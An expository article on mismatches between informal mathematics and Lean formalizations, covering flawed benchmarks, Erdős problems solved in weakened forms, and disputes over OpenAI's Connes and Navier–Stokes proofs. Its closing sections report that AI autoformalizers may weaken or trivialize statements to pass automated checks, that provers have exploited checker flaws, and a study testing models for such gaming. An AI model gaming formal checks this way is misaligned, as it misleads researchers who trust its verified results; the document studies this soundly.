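Corrected benchmarks can have faults of their own. In one repaired multiple-choice problem, the English options include 0, 1, 2 and log₂ 5, while the Lean version lists 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The theorem is still provable because the right answer, 2, is on both lists. The two reviews also conflict. Ospanov and colleagues say they supply a formal proof of every corrected statement, but the audit reports three counterexamples in each corrected version. A provable statement has no counterexample, so either one report is mistaken or the two groups examined different files.

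### Where the benchmarks stand now

Strong provers can now solve nearly all of miniF2F. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, lists Seed-Prover as solving 243 of the 244 test problems. If 13 of the original test statements are unprovable, no prover can solve more than 231 (94.7%) of that version, so Seed-Prover must have used one with repaired statements. Papers often do not name the version they used, according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, so two published scores may not refer to the same problems.

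Small general-purpose models also do well. *VERITAS* (2026) reports 86.9% with Claude Haiku 5.5, without extra training on Lean. As scores rise, a few bad statements matter more. In *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), four provers solved the same 203 problems and failed on the same 22. A dozen unprovable statements would be only a tenth of 120 failures, but could be more than half of 22.

Researchers still use the old sets. *Diffusion-Proof* (2026), for example, tests a new kind of prover on miniF2F and ProofNet. This is reasonable for comparing weak systems on identical files, but the best current provers have little room to improve on miniF2F. On benchmarks with more room, a low score may reflect bad statements as well as hard mathematics. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) gives its *CombiBench* results only "for reference" because its developers had found significant formalization problems in the set.

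Newer benchmarks are harder, and some include extra checks for mistakes. *FormalProofBench* (2026) has 200 advanced undergraduate and graduate problems, which six experienced Lean users selected and formalized. It includes a second round of human review because misformalizations were expected. Research-level statements need at least as much care. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes repairs to a benchmark drawn from *Formal Conjectures*. One faulty statement was a version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns spaces that resemble a four-dimensional sphere. The statement left out the Hausdorff condition, which requires any two distinct points to have neighborhoods that do not overlap. Without it, the statement also covers spaces that topologists would normally exclude, and one of them is a counterexample.

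## Open problems settled only in a misstated form

Solving a misstated benchmark exercise makes a prover's score slightly wrong, but solving a misstated open problem may lead people to believe that the prover has made a discovery.

Many of the documented cases involve problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, lists more than 1,200 problems by Erdős and his collaborators on a website. Erdős's wording was sometimes ambiguous, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each problem. In late November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Problem 124 to Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic. Within hours, Aristotle found a proof and wrote it in Lean.

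### The two versions of Problem 124

The problem concerns whole-number bases, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once.

The answer depends on whether 1, which is d⁰ for every base d, counts as a power. The easier version includes it. The harder version allows only powers from dᵏ upward, for some fixed k ≥ 1, and requires that the bases have no common factor. That requirement is necessary when 1 is excluded, because the bases 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 satisfy the inequality but sums of their remaining powers are always even.

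In Lean, the easier version can look like this:

```
theorem erdos_124_easier {r : ℕ} (d : Fin r → ℕ) (hd : ∀ i, 3 ≤ d i)
    (h : 1 ≤ ∑ i, 1 / ((d i : ℚ) - 1)) (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ a : Fin r → ℕ, (∀ i, ∀ c ∈ (d i).digits (a i), c ≤ 1) ∧
      n = ∑ i, a i := by
  sorry
```

Here `a i` is the part of n that comes from powers of the base `d i`. A number is a sum of different powers of d exactly when all its digits in base d are 0 or 1. For k = 1, the harder version also requires `d i ∣ a i`, which makes the last digit 0 and so rules out the power d^0 = 1. Without this condition, the research problem becomes easy enough to be an exercise.

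The easier version follows from Brown's criterion, a known result about infinite lists of positive whole numbers in increasing order, starting with 1. If each later number is at most 1 more than the sum of all the numbers before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries from the list, each used at most once. This works because if the entries so far produce every whole number up to their total S, and the next entry x is at most S + 1, then adding x to those sums extends the range to S + x without a gap.

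The list for Problem 124 contains all the powers of all the bases, including a separate 1 for each base. Let x be any entry after the 1s:

1. For a base d, let dᵉ be its first power that is not before x in the list. The earlier powers 1, d, …, dᵉ⁻¹ add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
2. Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1.
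3. So x is at most 1 more than the sum of the entries before it, and Brown's criterion applies.

For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the list of powers begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. Without the three 1s, the numbers 1, 2, 5, 6 and 8 cannot be written as sums of distinct terms from the list. The harder version requires a proof that such gaps eventually stop, and Brown's criterion alone does not prove that.

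### Where the condition went missing

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, Kevin Buzzard wrote that "before everyone goes crazy" somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was right. Bloom replied that Aristotle had correctly proved a problem that Erdős had posed in at least one source. The harder version appeared in a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, and the easier one in two 1997 problem collections by Erdős alone.

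*Formal Conjectures*, whose contributors wrote the Lean file, reports that the file had a different fault, an unintended extra hypothesis that Aristotle's proof did not need. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Alexeev's view that the proved statement was a faithful formalization of "(a strengthening of)" the conjecture on Bloom's website. The weakening therefore came from Erdős's wording, and comparing the Lean statement with the website would not have revealed it.

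It is less clear whether Erdős meant to pose the easier problem. Mindplex also quotes Terence Tao, who wrote that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis". Bloom thought Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. He also noted that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors overlooked it.

Bloom considered the solved version about as hard as a competition problem, a type AI was already good at solving. The problem had been open for almost 30 years, but he doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it. He had not tried it himself before adding it to his website.

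### Smaller openings of the same kind

Other Erdős problems had faults that made them easy to settle. Problem 56 concerns subsets of {1, …, N} that contain no k + 1 pairwise coprime numbers. One such subset consists of the numbers divisible by at least one of the first k primes, and Erdős conjectured that none is larger. The statement lacked the hypothesis that N is at least the k-th prime, so N = 2 and k = 2 give a counterexample. The only number up to 2 divisible by 2 or 3 is 2 itself, but {1, 2} is a larger set and has too few elements to contain three pairwise coprime numbers. Ahlswede and Khachatrian had already refuted the intended conjecture in the 1990s, but their counterexample had k = 212.

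In Problem 480, a condition was on the wrong variable. The problem takes an infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, and the claim is that infinitely many pairs m and n satisfy

|xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5 · n).

The Lean version mistakenly required m, rather than n, to be nonzero. For n = 0 the left side is 0, and the right side is 1/0, which is also 0 in Lean. Every pair (m, 0) therefore satisfies the inequality, and the theorem is trivial.

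*Formal Conjectures* describes two cases of loose wording about graphs. In one, Problem 128, the hypothesis is that every subgraph on at least half of a graph's n vertices has more than n²/50 edges. The source should have said "induced subgraph", which keeps all the graph's edges between its vertices. An ordinary subgraph may omit edges, even all of them, so no graph satisfies the hypothesis as written.

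Problem 918 has a history much like that of Problem 124. In a 1968 paper, Erdős and Hajnal asked for an infinite graph in which certain subgraphs need *at most* countably many colors. Erdős left out "at most" in a 1969 paper. Without those words, the problem rules out subgraphs that need only finitely many colors, and it has a trivial solution. The DeepMind prover AlphaProof found one for induced subgraphs, and commenters on Bloom's website found one for ordinary subgraphs.

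### Why open problems are especially exposed

A translator who formalizes a known theorem can test the statement by formalizing the known proof. If the statement is false, the proof will fail at some step, and if it is too weak, most of the proof may be unnecessary. An open problem has no known proof, so this test is not available.

Open problems also tend not to exclude degenerate cases explicitly. A human reader of Problem 56 would assume that N is large enough for the question to be interesting. But if a prover gets credit for any valid proof, nothing discourages it from using N = 2.

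A misstatement that makes an ordinary theorem false does limited damage, because nobody can prove the false statement. With an open problem, a prover may try to prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a counterexample at a value the formalizer forgot to exclude looks like a disproof of the conjecture.

Even a small share of faulty statements can produce a large share of the apparent solutions. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved 9, or about 2.5%. Suppose a prover can resolve 2.5% of faithful statements, and assume for illustration that 3% of all statements have a fault that lets it settle them at once. Out of 1,000 statements, it would settle 30 faulty ones and about 24 faithful ones, so more than half of its apparent solutions would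 be spurious. If it could resolve 20% of the faithful statements, the spurious share would fall to about 13%.

### How large projects check their statements

*Formal Conjectures* has 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research conjectures. Experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. Contributors who add a definition are encouraged to prove small theorems that test it, and more than a third of the collection is such tests and other basic facts about definitions. AlphaProof and other provers regularly try to prove or disprove the statements. When a prover settles an open conjecture, someone inspects the statement by hand.

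The project does not report how many apparent solutions exploited a misstatement, but it says that inspecting the provers' results "primarily reveals misformalizations", so these seem to outnumber real solutions. It also classifies the 291 corrected statements by cause: 252 had translation errors, 23 depended on conventions that the source left unstated, and 16 reproduced errors in the source itself. Even a perfect translation of the written text would have had the last two kinds of fault, which account for 39 statements, or 13%.

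The maintainers also audited a fixed set of 100 statements and found 14 unfaithful, which they describe as a lower bound. Of these, 7 had slightly different meanings but were at least as hard as intended, 4 were unprovable, and 3 were too weak. The set contains only solved problems and supporting statements, many of them simple tests, so the error rate for open conjectures could well be different.

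Tsoukalas and colleagues took their 353 Erdős statements from this collection, and experts on the team checked each solved statement against the original conjecture. They don't say how many solutions they rejected, but they name two problems, both involving the word "density", where their agent exposed an ambiguity.

The *natural density* of a set of whole numbers is the limit, as N grows, of the fraction of {1, …, N} that belongs to the set. This limit may not exist. For example, the fraction of numbers with an even number of digits is about 91% at N = 9,999 and about 9% at N = 99,999, and it keeps alternating between roughly these values. Such a set still has an *upper density* and a *lower density*, which are the highest and lowest values that the fraction keeps returning to.

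Part (i) of Problem 741 concerns a set A whose sums of two elements have positive density. The question is whether one can always split A into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. The agent proved that the answer is no for natural density. Bloom then observed that Erdős had probably meant upper density, and the agent proved that the answer is yes for that version. The agent also settled Problem 125 first for natural density and then, after a similar clarification, for lower density.

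A later paper took a stricter view of the nine results. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the nine statements come from only seven problems:

| Problem | Statements resolved | Status of the whole problem |
|---|---|---|
| 125, 152 and 846 | 1 each | Resolved |
| 26 | 1 | Resolved, through a stronger result about a variant |
| 741 | 2 | Marked as solved, but part (i) is still open for lower density |
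| 12 | 2 | Open, with two of three parts settled |
| 138 | 1 | Open, since the statement was a variant |

The collection lists parts and variants of a problem as separate theorems, so a faithful statement can cover only part of the problem named in a headline. This, rather than mistranslation, explains most of the difference between nine statements and four clearly resolved problems.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran their agent on 492 conjectures from the *On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences* (OEIS), which the AI model Gemini had selected and translated. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition of the sequence gave the right first few terms. Of the conjectures it proved, 44 then passed a manual review as correctly formalized and new. Tsoukalas and colleagues do not report how many others failed the review.

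Checking the first terms of a sequence tests its definition but not the rest of the conjecture. One of the proved conjectures is that the eighth root of a power series built from a sequence beginning 1, 48, 161856 has integer coefficients. If a translator had written "fourth root" by mistake, checking those three terms would not reveal the error.

Review will take more work as provers improve. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that a simpler agent has since resolved 147 of the same 492 formal statements, with a budget of $50 per statement.

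*FrontierMath Erdős* is a smaller benchmark with more attention to each problem. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that he considered the most interesting and difficult. The Lean statements for 50 of them came from *Formal Conjectures*, and where that collection had several versions, he picked the one that best represented the problem. An AI pipeline translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each translation. If the original problem was not well posed, he usually chose the hardest interpretation. A prover is therefore less likely to succeed by solving an easy version, although Bloom's choice may not be what Erdős intended.

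The benchmark checks every submitted proof with comparator, the tool described in the first section. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures within the standard budget of $300 per conjecture, and 3 more in additional attempts. The other four models resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom do not mention any solution that exploited a misstatement.

The solution to Problem 74 illustrates how a proof can ease the worry that it settles only a misstated problem. The conjecture was that certain graphs very close to being two-colorable can still need infinitely many colors. To refute it, GPT-6 Astra only had to show that some finite number of colors is always enough when the graphs are close enough to two-colorable. It proved that three are enough, using an argument that covers the typical cases and does not rely on an overlooked exception.

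### When a trivial proof is useful

Many maintainers of these collections welcome trivial proofs, because such proofs expose faults that reviewers missed. *Formal Conjectures* calls detecting flawed statements "a valuable reasoning signal". Its contributors pass corrections on to Bloom, who regularly adjusts the wording on his website.

Problem 728, as written, has a trivial solution. It asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a and b are both larger than some fixed fraction of n, and a + b exceeds n by more than a multiple of log n. If a = b = n, both products are n!·n!, and the other conditions hold once n is large. The corrected version rules this out by also requiring a + b to exceed n by less than some larger multiple of log n.

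The trivial solution had shown which condition was missing. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, directed by Kevin Barreto, then solved the corrected problem. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by AI without human help.

A misstated problem may need more than one correction. Problem 978 concerns whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (k − 2)-th power of any prime, and contributors needed several attempts to find the right hypotheses. One hypothesis excludes polynomials for which the (k − 2)-th power of the same prime divides f(n) for *every* n, since the answer for those is obviously no.

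In the thread about Problem 124, Joseph Myers suggested running an AI system on everything in *Formal Conjectures* and reporting its successes, its failures and the misstated problems it exposed. Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran their agent on all the Erdős problems in the collection and reported the number of successes and failures, but not the number of misstated problems. Readers could use that number to estimate how often a new claim of this kind is likely to be spurious.

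A misstatement is harder to notice when the resulting problem still takes effort to solve. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent solved a problem by the mathematician Ben Green under the assumption that certain functions take real values. Green then told them that he had meant complex values. They used numerical experiments to find a candidate counterexample to the intended claim, and the agent proved that it worked. Erdős, who died in 1996, cannot clarify Problem 124 in the same way.

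## Disputes over what a Lean proof shows

Critics can be wrong when they claim that a verified theorem does not establish the intended result. In August 2026, a critic argued that OpenAI's machine-checked counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes did not meet the conjecture's conditions, but this objection fails. In October, Bastounis and colleagues argued that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written one. Their objection is correct, but it concerns steps of the written proof and does not invalidate the theorem.

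### What Connes conjectured

Every group G has an algebra L(G), called its group von Neumann algebra. Each element of G shifts the square-summable functions on G, and L(G) contains everything you can get from these shifts by adding, multiplying and taking limits.

The algebra can lose a lot of information about the group. For the integers ℤ, it is the algebra of bounded measurable functions on a circle. For ℤ × ℤ/2, whose elements are pairs of an integer and a bit, it is the algebra of bounded measurable functions on two circles. One can cut a circle into two arcs and stretch each into a full circle without changing which functions are measurable. The two algebras are therefore isomorphic, although only ℤ × ℤ/2 has an element of order 2.

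Connes conjectured that this cannot happen for countable groups with two properties:

- *ICC*, short for "infinite conjugacy classes": the group is infinite, and every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates hgh⁻¹. Commutative groups fail this, because hgh⁻¹ is always g.
- *Property (T)*: if the group acts on a Hilbert space by length-preserving linear maps and barely moves some nonzero vector, then it fixes some nonzero vector exactly.

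Zhou (2026), in *ICC Property (T) Groups Without W\*-Superrigidity*, dates the conjecture to 1982 and explains that mathematicians later considered it too broad. A narrower version covers only certain lattices in Lie groups, and the counterexamples do not affect it.

OpenAI announced its counterexample on August 1 in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal model found the argument, people used the same model to write the manuscript, and the model then wrote the Lean proof. Zhou explains that each group combines a commutative group D with a group H that acts on it. The algebra depends on a space of points associated with D and on how H moves those points, but not on the rule for adding them. OpenAI found two addition rules that H preserves.

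Two-bit numbers are a small example. Every number plus itself is 0 if they are added without carrying, but with carrying, 1 + 1 is 2 and it takes four 1s to get back to 0, so 1 has order 4. One of OpenAI's groups has elements of order 4 and another has none, so the groups cannot be isomorphic, but their algebras are isomorphic. Variations on this construction give infinitely many groups, no two of them isomorphic, that all share one algebra.

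### Where the objection fails

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Within a day of the announcement, a critic claimed to have traced the whole Lean development and found that the groups are not ICC. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and commentators pointed out an apparent error in its group theory. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi still considered the dispute unresolved and took no side.

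Their description of the Lean file settles the matter, however. The formal statement, with its definitions, is 223 lines long. It explicitly requires the groups to be ICC and defines ICC in the standard way, so the kernel checked a proof that these groups are ICC.

Kallel and El Louadi say the disagreement is over whether certain lemmas, argued for one class of group extension, apply to the groups that OpenAI constructed. That would be a fair question about a written proof, which can apply a lemma where its conditions fail. In Lean, anyone who uses a lemma has to prove each of its conditions, and the kernel rejects the file if a proof is missing. To maintain that the groups are not ICC, a critic would have to show that the definition of ICC is wrong or that the kernel accepted an invalid proof. Kernels do have bugs, and one allowed a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July, but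 OpenAI also set up its files to be checked with a second, independent kernel.

Kallel and El Louadi classify the dispute as a special kind of mismatch that an auditor cannot resolve by reading the statement alone. That classification is wrong for a theorem that refutes a general conjecture, because any groups with the right properties refute it, whether or not they are the groups in the manuscript. A reader has to check that the 223 lines describe the right properties, but can ignore how the proof constructs the groups.

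### An objection that needed an answer

Those 223 lines contain 22 local definitions, including those of ICC, property (T) and the group von Neumann algebra, and an error in any of them could misformalize the theorem. Kallel and El Louadi raise one specific concern and leave it for an expert to settle.

Lean sorts its types into levels called *universes*, which prevent paradoxes such as those caused by a set of all sets. A definition that refers to "every Hilbert space" must specify a level. OpenAI's definition of property (T) covers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. In principle, a group could satisfy this definition but lack the real property because of a larger Hilbert space. That would be a harmful error, since property (T) is part of the theorem's claim about the groups.

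For countable groups, a short argument rules this out:

1. Suppose a countable group G acts on a Hilbert space of any size and barely moves some nonzero vector v.
2. G can carry v to only countably many vectors. The smallest closed subspace that contains them all therefore has a countable basis, and G maps this subspace to itself.
3. Every Hilbert space with a countable basis has an exact copy in Lean's lowest universe. The formal definition applies to that copy and provides a nonzero vector that G fixes. The corresponding vector in the original space is also fixed.

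OpenAI's groups are finitely generated, as Weisstein, in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, notes, so they are countable and the restriction makes no difference.

The statement also uses isomorphisms that preserve a "trace", a function that plays the role of an average, whereas the conjecture concerns isomorphisms of any kind. This difference can only strengthen the counterexample, because an isomorphism that preserves the trace is still an isomorphism.

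Kallel and El Louadi make a stronger complaint about who read the statement. They found no record of a specialist reading the 223 lines and explaining what they mean, although four weeks of public debate had produced a rebuttal, an investigation of the critic and more counterexamples. OpenAI labels the development "agent-reviewed" in its metadata, and some participants in the debate asked language models which side was right.

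### Other counterexamples, and a missing overbar

Anyone who distrusts OpenAI's groups can use the different groups in Zhou's counterexample, which Zhou had drafted by July 27 with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and independently of OpenAI. It keeps D and H fixed and changes only how H acts. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups, without reservation, as ICC groups with property (T).

A note on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, gives a third construction. Levent Alpöge reported, in a post that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that Anthropic's model Fable had solved five of OpenAI's ten problems within a day and without internet access. Alpöge then promised write-ups, and the note is probably one of them.

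One of the note's two groups shows how easy it is to misjudge whether a group is ICC. Its elements are pairs (v, g), where v is a vector of four integers and g is a matrix from the group Sp₄(ℤ). The matrix −I commutes with every other matrix, so it has only one conjugate in Sp₄(ℤ), and Sp₄(ℤ) is not ICC. In the larger group, though, conjugating (v, −I) by a vector m gives

(m, I)(v, −I)(m, I)⁻¹ = (v + 2m, −I),

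and there are infinitely many choices of m. A critic who looked only at the matrices would wrongly conclude that the larger group is not ICC either.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* that this support is limited. Zhou's pair of groups shows that the conjecture is false, but neither his pair nor the note's confirms OpenAI's stronger claim about an infinite family. Weisstein explains that the stronger claim also answers Sorin Popa's question of whether only finitely many groups of this kind can share an algebra. That answer rests on OpenAI's Lean proof and on a written argument that one reviewer in the audit found sound. Zhou used Lean to check only selected parts of his argument, and *Lean Pool* (2026), an AI-maintained archive of formal mathematics, lists a formalization of his counterexample as "conditional".

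The audit also covers a false alarm about another of the ten results, which concerns games played repeatedly by two players who share quantum entanglement. An early review reported that a lemma in the written proof confused winning with losing. The lemma's condition involves the probability that the players lose round i, written P(W̄ᵢ | …), where Wᵢ means that they win the round and the bar means "not". The software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The reviewer's objection was plausible for the altered formula, and one could even build a counterexample to that formula, but the objection did not apply to the one in the manuscript. The review has since been corrected.

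### A fluid with a force

On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described the proof as a solution of the Millennium Prize problem. According to a statement Willison quotes on his blog, OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to reach the result, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalize and verify it in Lean.

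The equations describe the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid that cannot be compressed:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force. The official problem offers four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them solves it. Leaving out the technical conditions, one can write A and C like this:

```
def StatementA : Prop := ∀ u₀, HasSmoothSolution u₀ 0
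def StatementC : Prop := ∃ u₀ f, ¬ HasSmoothSolution u₀ f
```

Statement A is that a fluid with no outside force always flows smoothly, whatever its initial velocity u₀. Statement C is that for some initial velocity and some smooth force, no smooth solution exists for all time. B and D are the corresponding statements for a fluid whose motion is periodic in space.

OpenAI proved C and D, which are not the negations of A and B. If A is false, then C is true, because one can take f = 0. But A and C could both be true, since the breakdown may require a nonzero force.

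The problem is still difficult when a force is allowed, because the official statement requires the force to stay smooth at all times. One can choose a velocity that becomes infinite at some moment and use the equation to work out the force that produces it, but that force will generally become infinite too. The difficulty is to find a velocity whose infinite terms cancel in the equation.

A Lean version of C is therefore faithful to the official problem, but it may not be the theorem a reader has in mind. The announcement that "the equations can develop a singularity" sounds like a claim about a fluid with no external force acting on it. Someone who reads it that way has misunderstood the result, even though the problem was translated correctly. As with Erdős Problem 124, readers need to know which version of the problem the proof settles.

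### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues compared two steps of the written proof with the closest parts of the Lean files and found differences in both steps. They do not dispute the formal theorem.

One step concerns a function F of two variables, y₁ and y₂, that repeats with period 1 in each and has average 0. The task is to find a function φ, also with average 0, that satisfies

(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F,

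and to bound its derivatives. According to the manuscript, bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to bound the first m derivatives of φ. The Lean version requires m + 5, which makes it weaker.

One can check the written version by hand. Split F into waves, one for each pair of integers k = (k₁, k₂), and suppose that F has m + j bounded derivatives. Up to constant factors:

1. The wave numbered k has a coefficient in F of size at most (1 + |k|)^−(m+j).
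2. Solving for φ divides this coefficient by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. That number may be close to 0, but dividing by it multiplies the coefficient by at most 1 + |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most (1 + |k|)^m.

The product of the three is (1 + |k|)^(1−j). The sum of these terms over all pairs of integers converges if the exponent is below −2. With j = 4 the exponent is −3, so the four extra derivatives in the manuscript suffice. The Lean proof needs one more derivative because it uses a separate lemma that requires an exponent of −4.

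The mismatch does not invalidate the final theorem. F is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order, and the weaker estimate is enough for the Lean proof. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the estimate with four derivatives cannot cite the Lean file for it.

### A different estimate for the pressure

The other mismatch is more fundamental. A proof of statement C needs a solution that breaks down, but it also has to show that any two solutions with the same initial velocity and force agree for as long as both are smooth. Otherwise, a different solution might stay smooth.

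Let w be the difference between their velocities and π the difference between their pressures. The argument restricts attention to a region of size R by means of a function χ_R that fades to 0 outside it. It then bounds the effect of the pressure near the edge, which is the integral of π w·∇χ_R, and lets R grow. For R ≥ 1, the two bounds are:

| Version | Upper bound, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
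| Manuscript | (1/R) · [(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)] |
| Lean | (B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4) |

B measures the size of w in the region, and A measures how quickly w varies there. Only the last terms match.

The bounds differ because the two proofs use different results. The manuscript cites a known theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, in a setting where that theorem is hard to prove. The Lean proof uses only the simplest case, which follows easily from Fourier analysis. To use that case, it has to bring in a derivative of w, which is where A comes from. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment and the manuscript's holds only at "almost every" moment.

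Bastounis and colleagues call the two bounds hard to compare, and neither obviously implies the other. But a standard Sobolev inequality shows that B is at most a constant times 1 + A, and substituting this into either bound gives at most a constant times (1 + A)^(3/2)/R. The fluid's viscosity contributes a term proportional to A² that works in the opposite direction, and for large R this outweighs the pressure term apart from an error that tends to 0. Either bound should therefore suffice.

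### How an argument can change unnoticed

Bastounis and colleagues attribute the mismatches to how such AI systems work. The system starts with a faithful formal statement and a written proof. Using the written proof as a guide, it drafts a Lean proof, submits it to Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts it. This loop doesn't test whether the accepted proof still follows the written one. If a written step is wrong, a faithful translation of it will keep failing, and the system can finish only by departing from the written proof.

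A Lean version can also depart from the original proof when that proof is correct. ChatGPT was given a correct proof that, for a real symmetric matrix A with entries aᵢⱼ, the trace of A² is never negative. The proof first changes coordinates to make A diagonal. ChatGPT's Lean version skipped that step and used the fact that the trace is the sum of all the aᵢⱼ². This argument is shorter and just as valid, so it would satisfy an author who only wanted the theorem, but it would not tell an author who wanted to check the original argument whether the change of coordinates was correct.

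They state that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. But in their abstract they warn that this kind of process "may offer no confidence" in the written argument. That seems too strong for these two steps. In each case Lean verified a statement close to the written claim, which is some evidence that the written claim is right, though much weaker than a proof of it.

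It is also unclear how much OpenAI had promised to formalize. Its repository describes the files as formalizations of "the results presented in" its papers, which could mean the main theorems or every numbered estimate. The missing estimate with m + 4 derivatives is an omission only if the phrase covers every numbered estimate.

To find the mismatches, Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT which passage worried them and asked for discrepancies. It answered in about three minutes each time. Such a leading question invites false alarms, but they then traced both differences through the Lean code themselves. They have not done this for OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Based on a preliminary look, they predict that substantial mismatches there are very likely.

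### Carrying the changes back

A repair made during formalization helps readers of the written proof only if someone tells them about it. At the author's request, GPT-5.6 Sol formalized almost all of *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) in eight days of continuous work. On the second day, the formalization exposed gaps in the written arguments for two cases, which several separate AI reviews had missed. The model repaired the written arguments as well as the Lean proofs.

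When the formalization seemed complete, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on extra hypotheses that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions. Lean had correctly verified a weaker theorem than the one in the paper, and removing those hypotheses took further work.

Where a difference remains, authors can list it. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) has an appendix describing how its Lean proofs depart from the written ones. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that pairs statements in the paper with the Lean theorems that prove them and notes any change of form. The accompanying text explains that one lemma has no formal version because the Lean proof takes a more direct route, and that a formal definition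 requires a graph to have degree at least 7 where the paper requires only 5. It says the second difference is harmless because every random graph in the paper has a larger degree. Readers can check such an explanation quickly, without first having to find the difference themselves.

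## How AI autoformalizers misstate theorems

An autoformalizer, an AI system that translates mathematics into a formal language, can get a better score by mistranslating a theorem, because developers usually grade its output with something Lean can check automatically. If the test is whether the statement compiles, an empty statement does as well as a faithful one. A weakened statement does better than a faithful one when the test is whether a prover can prove it, because weaker statements are easier to prove.

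The incentive to misstate a theorem is strongest when one model writes both the statement and the proof. A prover given a fixed statement, as with Erdős Problem 124, can exploit only the weaknesses already in it, but a model that also writes the statement can replace a hard theorem with an easy one, and the kernel will accept a valid proof of it.

An autoformalizer can produce proved misstatements without any tendency to cheat. Suppose a theorem is too hard for the prover, and the translator mistakenly trivializes it in 2% of attempts. If the system keeps trying until something passes, the chance of a "success" within 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and every such success is a misstatement. Provers trained by reinforcement learning have also exploited flaws in the checking software itself.

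### Errors, repairs and bent statements

An unfaithful statement can be an honest error, such as a misreading of the source or of a Mathlib function. It can be a silent repair, in which the source is wrong and the system translates what it should have said. Or the system may have bent the statement because the faithful version resisted proof. The finished Lean file can look the same in each case, so telling them apart takes evidence about how it came about:

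| Cause | When to expect it | A way to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Whether or not anything has to be proved; it makes some statements false and others easier | Ask for the statement alone and see whether the error persists |
| Silent repair | When the source is false or incomplete | Plant a mistake in the source and see whether the translation keeps it |
| Bent statement | When the faithful version resists proof | Save the statement before the proof attempt and compare it with the final one |

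A retry loop keeps whichever attempt works, so it can produce a statement that looks deliberately distorted even when it wasn't. Ruling this out requires all the attempts, including the rejected ones. The model's written reasoning can also help, for example if it includes a remark that a certain reading would make the theorem trivial.

### A search for gaming

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this behavior in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used 303 logic puzzles, 203 from the FOLIO dataset and 100 from the Multi-LogiEval dataset. Each puzzle gives premises and a conclusion in English. The model has to decide whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain, and to support an answer of true or false with a Lean proof.

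These puzzles don't use Mathlib's definitions. The model invents its own vocabulary and writes the premises as axioms, as in this example from the study's prompts:

```
axiom obj : Type
axiom Cat : obj
axiom Blue : obj → Prop
axiom Nice : obj → Prop
axiom T1 : Blue Cat
axiom R1 : ∀ x : obj, Blue x → Nice x

theorem cat_nice : Nice Cat := R1 Cat T1
```

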